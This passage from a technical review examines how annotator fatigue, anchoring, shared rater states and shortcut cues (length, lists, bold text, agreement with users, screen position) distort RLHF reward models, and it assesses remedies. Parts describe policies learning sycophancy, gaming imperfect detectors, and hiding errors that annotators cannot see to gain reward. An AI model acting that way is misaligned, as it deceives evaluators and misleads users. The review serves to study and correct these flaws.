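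Reinforcement learning passes the imbalance on to the policy. With a drift penalty of λ = 1, a policy that started out giving the two answers equally often would, if fully optimized, give the better one 88% of the time in coding and 65% in medicine. Lowering λ to about 0.3 would restore the intended pressure toward the better answer in medicine but more than triple it in coding. If the order had been random, a single adjustment to λ would suit both subjects.

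### How much care annotators lose

Direct evidence from preference tasks is scarce, partly because the more widely used RLHF datasets lack time records, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. One small exception is *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025), which divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five. One group made two-way choices, another used a five-point scale, and the third used sliders to record support, opposition and hesitation. Du reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour with two-way choices, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders, which were Du's own method.

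Du does not define the quality measure or give error bars. With five people in a group, one or two who tire easily could produce the difference. The size of the decline is also hard to interpret. If 0.08 means eight percentage points of accuracy an hour, an annotator who started at 90% would be no more accurate than chance after five hours.

Much larger studies exist for other kinds of labelling. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed labels that Microsoft collects to evaluate its search engine, Bing. Trained judges rated web pages on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to 0–100. Over a session, scores rose by 1.09 points per hour, successive scores became more alike, and judges spent about 0.16 seconds less on each label than on the one before. Time of day had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 3.79 points below average in the small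 hours to 2.71 above average at other times. The judges were paid by the hour and audited regularly, so Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training and more reason to hurry.

These figures concern the relevance and quality of search results and do not translate directly into errors in preference labels. If a tired judge rates everything a point too high, the error cancels when the judge compares two answers. The shrinking differences between scores and the faster work are more worrying, and Thomas and colleagues interpret them as falling effort. They also found that judges rated a website about half a point higher each time they saw it again. A similar liking for familiar material might not cancel in a comparison, because one answer's style could be more familiar than the other's.

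Annotators can get faster without getting less accurate, however. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) followed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, through almost nine million annotations of images over periods of up to nine months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% in describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% in writing questions and answers about them. Accuracy in checking other workers' answers rose from 88.1% to 89.0%, while the time per check fell by about a quarter.

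The study by Hata and colleagues is the best evidence against a large decline over months, but it is weaker evidence about a single long session. It measured progress through each worker's whole time on the task, so a bad final hour each day would not show up in the average. The workers could also stop whenever they felt tired, and checking whether a zebra has stripes takes less effort than comparing two long medical answers.

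Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined a dataset of people sorting small photographs into ten categories. They found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session. The researchers searched for such people, so the finding shows that checks can miss a decline, but not how common declines are. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The drop could reflect lost concentration or a growing readiness to report something suspicious.

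The sharpest decline in agreement over a project appears in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first of seven batches to 60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Two of the three also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which may be a sign that they were paying less attention.

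Speed did not explain the drop in agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and they spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about. The time between annotators' labels mattered much more. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart.

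Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this gap partly to standards that shift between sessions. But the students also spread the later batches over more days as exams approached, so the effect of the delay cannot be separated from that of fatigue or lost interest. The annotation tool hid the students' labels from one another, but near-perfect agreement within a minute might also mean they were talking.

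### Carry-over from earlier items

Earlier items can influence a judgement even when the annotator is alert. In the Bing data, judges whose first label in a session was "bad" were 9% more likely than average to use "bad" again later in the session, and those who began with "perfect" were 47% more likely to repeat it. Some of this pattern would appear without any carry-over, because some judges are consistently generous. But the resemblance to the first label faded over about ten labels, which fits a temporary influence better than a lasting tendency to be generous. Psychologists call this influence anchoring, because later judgements stay close to an initial reference point.

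Carry-over can also push judgements away from earlier items instead of towards them. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a text seemed more objective when it came after several highly subjective ones in a row. Because carry-over can work in either direction, a developer cannot remove it with a single fixed correction.

Annotators also need time to learn what range of quality to expect. The experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) had 240 workers score the same five items, two for each of the 120 possible orders. Scores for good and bad items were close together at the start and moved apart as workers saw more items. A side-by-side comparison partly avoids this problem because the alternative is on the screen, but the problem remains with graded preference labels because an annotator still has to decide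 how large a difference deserves "much better". A developer who trains on grades might therefore discard each annotator's first few, or have the annotator redo them later.

An item's position sometimes changes the label it receives. An abstract from Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024), a meeting of Germany's federal statistics office, describes tweets that researchers grouped at random into ordered batches of 50. Annotators were less likely to label a tweet as hate speech or offensive language if it came later in the batch, and this held under all five versions of the task. Fatigue could explain this, as could growing used to offensive language. The cause matters for a reward model because fatigue that leads to guessing shrinks the reward gap between a polite and an offensive answer, while a higher tolerance for offence changes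 what the annotators prefer.

### Shifts that many annotators share

Averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions, so an error that many annotators make in the same direction remains however many labels the developer collects.

Bing's engineers saw such a case in April 2021. A quality score based on tens of thousands of labels a day normally varied by about 0.1 points, but moved by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The change came mainly from judges in a few countries, and it disappeared when Microsoft collected new labels. Thomas and colleagues suspect the cause was a religious festival that began at the same time and may have left some judges tired or hungry, but they could not confirm it.

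Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators working under sustained distress come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation. Suppose a validating answer and a more balanced one are equally good, so annotators would normally choose each half the time. If 20% of the labels come from distressed annotators, who choose the validating answer 65% of the time, it wins 53% of all comparisons. The reward model then learns to score it 0.12 higher, and collecting more labels from the same mix of annotators makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

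Training can enlarge the effect of a gap as small as 0.12. In the ideal policy, the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of exp(gap/λ), so with λ = 0.1 this gap would raise the odds of the validating answer over the balanced one by a factor of 3.3.

Shared working conditions can also make annotators' judgements more alike. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent annotators. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, this correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not cause it.

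All of these numbers are illustrations, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who view violent and abusive material, and nobody has shown that this strain alters preference labels. The most direct of their five predictions is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records for individual annotators can test this.

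The other four predictions concern finished models, so outsiders can test them. For example, validation should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and close to normal on neutral questions. This pattern alone would be weak evidence, because a company may have designed its model to be warm with distressed users. The hypothesis would lose support if label patterns stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

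### Random order, checks and shorter sessions

Random ordering is the easiest protection. It spreads tiredness and carry-over evenly across subjects, but it does not make anyone more careful. In the coding and medicine example, it raises the learned gap in medicine from 0.63 to 1.19 but lowers the gap in coding from 2 to 1.19. Mixing subjects may also reduce accuracy. Thomas and colleagues found that accuracy on items with known answers was 0.3 percentage points lower for each additional kind of task a judge worked on in a day, although judges who were already struggling may have switched tasks more often.

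Shuffling items within a session cannot correct for changes in the annotator between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of antithesis, a rhetorical contrast, in research papers. One annotator called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch labelled on another day, with no trend within either batch. Because the items were in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than the absolute rates.

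Each weekly batch of preference data may contain new topics or answers from a newer model. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing the jobs for all compared systems at the same time and repeating some items across batches. Repeating items requires extra labels, but without them a developer cannot tell whether the annotators have changed or the pairs have become harder.

Check items with an obvious right answer can reveal guessing, but developers have to compare results from different parts of the session. An annotator passes such an item with probability (1 + h)/2, which is 100% when h is 1 and 70% when h is 0.4. Someone with an h of 1 in the first half of a session and 0.4 in the second would average 85% and could easily clear an overall pass mark of 80%. Obvious items also miss annotators who are alert enough to spot an absurd answer but no longer read difficult items closely.

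Expert review requires checking many labels because careful people also disagree about close pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated that even the best possible test would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to distinguish careful from careless work on three of four preference datasets. For someone who produces 1,000 labels a week, that is between a tenth and a half of their weekly output, and measuring each part of the day separately would multiply the work.

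Liu and colleagues prefer hidden repeats, which compare each annotator's choices only with their own earlier ones. They expect careful people to repeat their choices almost every time. The 68% retest rate in the previous section casts doubt on this, since close calls alone could explain a rate that low. So a fall in agreement from early to late repeats of similar pairs is better evidence of tiredness than a low overall rate.

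Thomas and colleagues also suggest limiting how many items a person labels in a session or a day. A limit requires more annotators and more training, and it reduces the income of people who would have stayed accurate. Hata and colleagues' results suggest that letting annotators stop when they choose may have much of the same benefit, if pay or deadlines don't push them to continue.

### Paying for care

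Liu and colleagues treat h as a choice. Care takes effort, the company cannot observe it directly, and the annotator decides how much to give after seeing the contract. They compared a fixed bonus for passing a quality check with pay proportional to the share of checks passed. Under both schemes the company does worse than if it could observe care perfectly, but the loss shrinks as it checks more labels. Checking 400 labels instead of 100 cuts the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under the fixed bonus.

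The mathematics assumes that people adjust their effort to the contract, but Hata and colleagues found little sign of this. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a task that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on recent check items, and showed some of them their running score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four conditions, with no significant effect of the requirement. The requirement did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% requirement and could see their score, 200 stopped once their score fell below it.

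The experiment varied the risk of rejection, not the size of a bonus, and the task was easy, so better pay might still make workers more careful on difficult comparisons. The results suggest that quality requirements work mainly by selecting workers. Selection can happen early, since a worker's average over the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of the project to within 3.4 points on average. A worker who starts well but tires during long sessions would still pass this screening.

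Developers have no such contract with ordinary chatbot users who are asked which of two answers they prefer, and cannot easily give them check items or repeats. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, instead generate one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time and a user does so 62% of the time, the careful-or-guessing model implies an h of 0.6 for that user. Estimating one user's h to within about 0.1 would take about 600 comparisons, far too many to track a change during an evening. The method also assumes that all attentive users would prefer the stronger model's answers equally often on average, so it could discard an attentive user who likes the weaker model's style.

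### Response times

Developers can easily record how long each choice takes, but a quick choice can have several causes. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, as they gain practice, and when they stop reading carefully.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the first of these patterns to train reward models. The method groups comparisons, for example by annotator, and ranks those in each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. Comparing times only within a group prevents a naturally quick annotator from appearing to have stronger preferences than everyone else. In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, the method needed 61–83% as much data as standard training to reach the same accuracy.

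The method performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of choices by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate and justify their choices. When the researchers instead ranked comparisons by how much four annotators agreed, the method raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test by 3.0 percentage points over standard training.

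Tiredness could make response times misleading. If an annotator starts clicking quickly without reading, the method treats those choices as the strongest preferences and trains the reward model to give those pairs the largest reward gaps. Grouping by annotator does not prevent this, because careful morning choices and careless evening ones end up in the same ranking. Grouping by session and by position within the session would help, but it would leave fewer comparisons in each group and still could not distinguish an easy pair from a moment of inattention.

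## Judging by length, format and agreement instead of quality

An annotator who wants to finish quickly can pick the longer answer, or the one with the neater list, instead of guessing. This takes seconds and is often right. A shortcut cue is a surface feature that changes an annotator's choice between two answers whose quality they could have judged. If they could not have judged it, the problem is a hidden error instead.

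Length is a hard case because it is sometimes part of quality. Adding a missing oven temperature to a bread recipe makes it longer and better, so an annotator who prefers the longer version is not using a shortcut. Adding a paragraph on the history of bread makes the recipe longer without helping anyone bake. If the annotator prefers that version too, and would not defend the choice after a careful reading, they are judging by length. Some cases are unclear, since a beginner may need a repeated instruction that an experienced baker finds tedious. A correlation between length and choice is therefore not enough to show that annotators are using a shortcut.

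### What a constant bonus does to the scores

Suppose annotators in the four-answer example add 1.5 to their private score for any long answer. A (correct and short) stays at 2, while B (correct but padded) rises from 1 to 2.5. C (wrong and short) stays at 0, and D (wrong and long) rises from −1 to 0.5. The annotators still follow the Bradley–Terry formula but apply it to the shifted scores.

| Pair | True gap | Gap with the bonus | First answer wins, no bonus | First answer wins, with bonus |
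|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | −0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.5 | 73% | 92% |
| C against D | 1 | −0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| A against C | 2 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| B against D | 2 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| A against D | 3 | 1.5 | 95% | 82% |

The reward model learns the shifted scores and ranks the padded answer above the concise one. Flipping fewer than half of the labels at random never changes the order, but a cue reverses it whenever its bonus is larger than the true gap between the answers. In this example, any bonus above 1 puts B ahead of A, and a bonus above 3 would put the long wrong answer ahead of the short correct one.

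Collecting more labels makes the reward model's estimate more precise but doesn't correct the wrong ranking. The estimated reward gap between A and B is −0.5, give or take about 0.4, with 100 labels, and still −0.5, give or take 0.04, with 10,000.

The usual checks also miss the problem. Checking whether the gaps are consistent does not reveal it, because these gaps add up exactly, unlike those left by random flips. Testing on held-out labels from the same annotators does not reveal it either, because those labels contain the same bias. The biased reward model would match 79% of them, whereas a reward model with the true rewards would match only 71%.

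Best-of-N selection using the biased scores then favours padded answers. For the policy in the earlier example, it raises the average true reward from 0.98 to 1.22 at N = 3, because it picks both A and B over C. With more candidates it also picks B over A, and the average falls back to 1.00, whereas correct scores would have raised it towards 2.

### Length

The best-known early evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Prasann Singhal and colleagues. Across three datasets, they found that RLHF relied surprisingly heavily on making answers longer, and they questioned whether its reported improvements reflected better answers.

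Reward-model scores still correlate with answer length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations on RewardBench 2 of 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI and 0.27 for one from Skywork, although their developers had trained these models to have no length bias. A correction meant to remove the remaining bias raised the first correlation to 0.44 on this new data and did not significantly change the second. Some of the correlation may be justified, because the longer answers in the test may also be better.

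The same uncertainty affects figures for human choices. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two AI models. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In a different dataset, judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Stronger models may write longer answers, so neither difference measures how much the judges relied on length instead of quality.

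### Lists, bold text and emojis

In the Arena votes, preferred answers were also more likely than rejected ones to contain lists (39% against 32%) and bold text (7.6% against 4.5%). Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4's judgments usually favour these features more strongly than people's do, and that they also favour emojis and links, for which the study found no human preference.

To isolate formatting from content, one study removed a given feature from answers and asked AI judges to compare the versions with and without it, using 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, with emojis in 87%, and with a list in 76%. People did not judge these pairs, so the cleanest evidence on formatting comes from AI judges.

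A reward model can pick up a format bias from very few labels. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from a training set, then added pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always beat the plain one. Without the added pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%. Each addition was a few hundred pairs at most.

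This experiment is close to a worst case. The two answers in each added pair differed only in format, so nothing else could explain the label, and the rest of the data contained no formatted answers to counter it. In ordinary data, annotators sometimes prefer the answer with a list and sometimes reject it. The experiment does show that even a small share of biased labels can bias a reward model if they are almost the only evidence about a feature.

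Zhang and colleagues then used the biased reward models to train policies. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning. Bold text and lists became much more common when the policy generated fresh answers during training and the reward model labelled them than when all the answers came from the starting model. Adding a list is easier than improving the content, and a policy that keeps generating new answers has more chances to learn to add lists.

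The judge's instructions may also affect format bias. Format differences were smaller in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 first rated each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rating these qualities separately draws attention away from format. The answers in UltraFeedback also differ from those in the other datasets, so a developer would need to test the idea by having human annotators judge the same pairs with and without separate ratings.

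### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) discusses work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that an annotator may prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief either because agreement seems more supportive or because the annotator shares the belief. The second case is a hidden error, because the annotator does not know that the answer is wrong. It should be more common when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that separate labellers would produce less sycophantic reward models, but nobody has yet tested this.

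A reward model may not learn to favour agreement even if annotators usually do, because its overall preference depends on the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over a correcting one. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time on nine pairs, but only 5% of the time on a tenth, where agreement would be absurd. The log-odds are about 0.2 for each of the nine pairs and −2.9 for the tenth. The average is about −0.1, so the reward model scores correction slightly higher overall.

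Optimisation can increase agreement even when agreeing answers score lower on average, because it favours the highest-scoring answers. For example, if every correcting answer to a prompt scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.5 and the other 10%, which are very persuasive, score 3, then agreeing answers average only 0.75. A lower drift penalty λ allows stronger optimisation. If the starting policy agrees half the time, the ideal policy agrees 49% of the time at λ = 5, 56% at λ = 1 and 85% at λ = 0.5.

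Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by suggesting a wrong answer while expressing doubt about it. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N increased, best-of-N selection made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimisation therefore amplifies whichever tendency the reward model favours on a given prompt. The experiment does not establish that human labels caused the higher scores for agreement, since a reward model may also fail to recognise the right answer.

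Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the example above, at λ = 1, subtracting 0.25 would bring agreement back to 50%. To apply this correction, the developer has to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, including when an answer implies it through selective framing. A policy trained against a faulty detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

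### Position on the screen

Position is easier to deal with because the developer controls it. If annotators picked the right-hand answer four times out of five when two answers were equally good, that answer would in effect have a reward bonus of 1.39.

Even if the developer randomises the order, some damage remains. If the true gap is 1, the better answer wins 92% of comparisons when it is on the right and 40% when it is on the left. The average is 66%, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.66. Randomisation turns the bias towards one side into something much like random flips. A developer who records where each answer appeared can do better by adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimating the position bonus along with the scores.

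If answer positions aren't randomised, the reward model can learn the position bonus as a bonus for quality or style. For example, if an interface always put the newer model's answer on the right, the reward model would learn to add as much as 1.39 points for whatever distinguishes the newer model's writing.

### Cues that the reward model adds by itself

A reward model can be biased even when the annotators were not. In Wu's experiments, randomly flipping labels was enough to make reward models rely more on length. Better instructions may help biased annotators, but they will not correct a bias that was already in the network.

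One way to separate the sources is to show people and reward models the same rewritten answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared these two rewrites with each other, which reduces the risk that other traces of rewriting affected the result. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

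Across the five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people, a mild dislike, and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Reward models differed from the human majority most often on vagueness and jargon, where they made the opposite choice on more than half the pairs. They differed least on list structure, at about 15% of pairs. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people mostly chose it too.

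The training data fits this contrast. When only one of two answers was structured, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The preference for lists thus seems to come from the labels, whereas the reward models greatly exaggerated whatever weak preference for jargon the labels contained.

A gap between these percentages doesn't always mean that the reward model exaggerates the human preference. If people choose the list in 65.5% of otherwise equal pairs, the correct bonus for a list is 0.64, the log-odds of that choice. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would score the list higher in all of those pairs. A fair comparison would be between the learned bonus and the human log-odds. The overall disagreement rate of 39.4% is also hard to interpret, because the majority vote of three people is noisy on close pairs. If 60% of people would prefer one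 version, a perfect reward model would still disagree with the majority of three 35% of the time. The opposite signs of the two correlations are stronger evidence.

A second approach compares a reward model before and after it learns from a set of human labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) used two related reward models, only one of which was trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 Turbo marked 19 features of each text, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the score. The estimated effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 without the human labels to 2.09 with them, while the effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

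These labels apparently weakened the reward model's preference for eloquent text rather than creating it. However, the earlier model was trained on other preference data, so the bonus it gave eloquent text may have come from a different group of annotators. The labels also left the later reward model vulnerable to changes in tone. It became more likely to contradict the human choice when Revel and colleagues rewrote texts in a more positive tone.

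### Scoring quality and format separately

One remedy gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score and a format score. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the annotators' choices in the usual way. An extra penalty pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with a count of the unwanted feature, such as the number of bold words, and the format score towards a high correlation with that count. The format score captures the annotators' liking for bold text, and the developer then discards that score and uses only the quality score.

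Zhang and colleagues tested this on bold text and lists. Without the penalty, their reward model scored the bold version higher in 89% of pairs and the list version higher in 92.5%. With the penalty, these figures fell to 50.5% and 53%. Accuracy on RewardBench changed little in three categories with the penalty and rose from 85.1% to 89.7% in reasoning. They measured this accuracy after removing pairs whose format might have influenced the label.

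Rare features needed an additional step. Bold text appeared in fewer than 2% of answers, so many training batches contained none and the correlation was unstable. The first penalty on bold text cut accuracy on chat questions from 98% to 84%. Grouping the pairs that contained bold text, and skipping the penalty elsewhere, restored accuracy to 98%. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists worked worse than the two-output method. It removed the format bias but discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 71% to 64%.

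Zero correlation with length is not always the right target for a quality score. In the four-answer example, annotators wrongly score the padded answer B 0.5 above the concise answer A. A quality score with no relation to length would rate them equally, although A is truly better by 1. Where longer answers really are more complete, the same constraint would instead score them too low.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

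Another approach leaves the features alone and asks whether each label looks biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a number β, the rationality parameter, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i over j) = σ(β(r(i) − r(j)))

When β is high, the choice closely follows the rewards, and when it is zero, the choice is random. Standard training sets β to 1 for every label. Horter and colleagues have an AI judge estimate the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, then set β = σ(k(θ − D)). The threshold θ sets where the reduction begins, and k sets how steep it is. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and has almost no effect on training. A label from an annotator who resists the bias keeps nearly full weight, because D depends on the chosen answer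 and not on how strongly the question invites the bias.

A test of the method used about 29,000 questions that tempt people into errors such as the sunk cost fallacy. Simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these preferences, the language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Standard training reduced this to 1.8%, because the model learned to almost always choose the answer that the majority favoured. With adjustable β, the model was correct 67.6% of the time.

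The size of the improvement depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved on standard training by over 80 percentage points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 checked examples of each type to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there.

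They did not test length, format or agreement, which may be harder. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold text shows that an AI judge can share the bias it is supposed to detect. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose the more sycophantic version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A judge might do better if asked which answer is more biased instead of which is better, but a developer would have to check.

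The method also gives the judge a lot of power. If three annotators choose B and one chooses A, and the judge assigns the β values of 0.02 and 0.98 from the example above, the reward model would learn to score A about 3.6 higher than B. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting an AI overrule people's stated choices, and defend it only for biases that psychologists have documented over many years. A liking for lists differs in kind from a mistake about probability.

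### Training on ties

A third remedy adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the cue. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, label the winner of each such pair at random and train on it with the ordinary loss. If the reward gap on a tie is m, the average loss over both possible labels is

loss = −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

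which is lowest when m = 0. Since the two answers differ only in the cue, training can close the gap only by reducing the weight on the cue.

Ties weaken a bias without removing it. Suppose annotators pick the answer with a list four times out of five when quality is equal, which gives the list a bonus of 1.39. Adding one randomly labelled tie for every such comparison lowers the list's share of wins to 65% and the bonus to 0.62. Adding three lowers the bonus to 0.30.

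Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the size of the lobby, correlated with quality in the training data but did not affect it. Standard DPO chose the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data but only 64% when the correlation was reversed. Adding ties raised accuracy under reversal to 87% and left accuracy on similar data unchanged. In a separate experiment with a simpler network, accuracy under reversal stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs, then reached about 70% with ties.

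The labels in these experiments reflected quality, and the irrelevant features misled the model only because they were correlated with it. The results show that ties can reduce the model's reliance on such a feature, but not how well ties work when annotators themselves favour it.

The main difficulty is finding real ties. If annotators give lists a bonus of 1.39, a list and a plain answer look equally good to them when the plain answer is 1.39 better, and training on that apparent tie would preserve the bias. In a discussion of the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, one of the researchers accepts that ties can be no better than the judgement used to find them. Ties chosen by careful judges could still reduce a bias in hurried labels.

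Developers can avoid the problem for some cues by making ties directly. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (October 2026) created ties by deleting the emojis from an answer and pairing the edited version with the original. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so they first trained a model on ordinary pairs and then selected the ties with the largest score gaps. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy with 500 selected ties was 92.1% on the hotel task and 68.4% on an emoji task, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 randomly chosen ties.

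Selecting ties this way carries a risk outside such controlled tasks, because a large gap on a supposed tie may mean either that the model relies on a cue or that one answer really is better. If some of the ties are mislabeled, choosing those with the largest gaps could pick out the worst mistakes.

### When removing a cue removes a preference

One objection to all of these remedies is that people may want the feature. Lists can make instructions easier to follow, and in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment people, like the reward models, usually preferred them when the content was otherwise similar. A developer who forced the bonus for lists to zero would discard some of what the annotators wanted.

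The objection is a good argument against aiming for zero, but not against correcting for cues. A developer can have people compare matched versions without time pressure, separately for each kind of request, and use the preference that remains as the target. If careful readers choose a list 60% of the time for instructions, the right bonus for a list is 0.41 for those requests, but it may well be negative for a letter of condolence.

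Tests also need to cover both directions. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A reward model that favours longer answers will do badly on this set, but one that always favours short, plain answers would do very well. Only a matching set in which people preferred the longer answer would expose that overcorrection.

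Removing one cue can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning and subtracted points for every 100 tokens, or word fragments, in an answer. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither change occurred when they trained the model without the length penalty. Expressing doubt takes extra words, which may be one reason the model stopped doing it.

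Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. The difference appears only in the new answers that a policy produces when it optimises the corrected scores. They reviewed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward model, then checking correctness and changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

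## Errors the annotator cannot see

A hidden error is a fault that the annotator lacks the knowledge, time or information to detect. Even a careful, sincere annotator can prefer the worse of two answers when spotting its fault would take medical training, another hour or a file they weren't shown.

A hidden error differs from a shortcut cue in that more attention would not have changed the label. If an answer recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug, a pharmacist who picks it for its neat layout has used a shortcut cue, because a closer look would have exposed the mistake. The error is hidden from someone with no medical knowledge, who could read the answer five times and still pick it. This test has to hold the annotator's knowledge, time and information fixed, because almost any error could be found with unlimited amounts of all three.

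In practice, annotators can miss errors both because they take shortcuts and because they lack knowledge. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) often skimmed for familiar terms such as country names, and they struggled to detect both logical contradictions and subtle biases. Close reading would expose many contradictions, so missing them suggests that the evaluators took a shortcut. Recognising a subtle bias may take subject knowledge that the evaluator lacks.

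### Why hiding an error pays

In the four-answer example, suppose annotators always notice that C (wrong and short) is wrong, but take D (wrong and long) for correct 70% of the time. When they miss the error, D looks like a correct but padded answer and seems to be worth 1, the same as B. When they notice it, they value D at its true −1. The chance that D beats C is then

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−1) = 0.59

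The other comparisons with D change in the same way.

| Pair | True gap | First answer wins, error always noticed | First answer wins, error missed 70% of the time | Gap implied by this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against D | 3 | 95% | 80% | 1.37 |
| B against D | 2 | 88% | 61% | 0.47 |
| C against D | 1 | 73% | 41% | −0.37 |

The reward model learns to score D above C, although D is worse. This happens whenever annotators miss the error more than half the time. When a question is too hard for the policy and it can produce only C or D, it therefore gets a higher reward for hiding its error. If the policy starts out giving each answer half the time, the ideal policy at a drift penalty of λ = 0.1 gives D 98% of the time.

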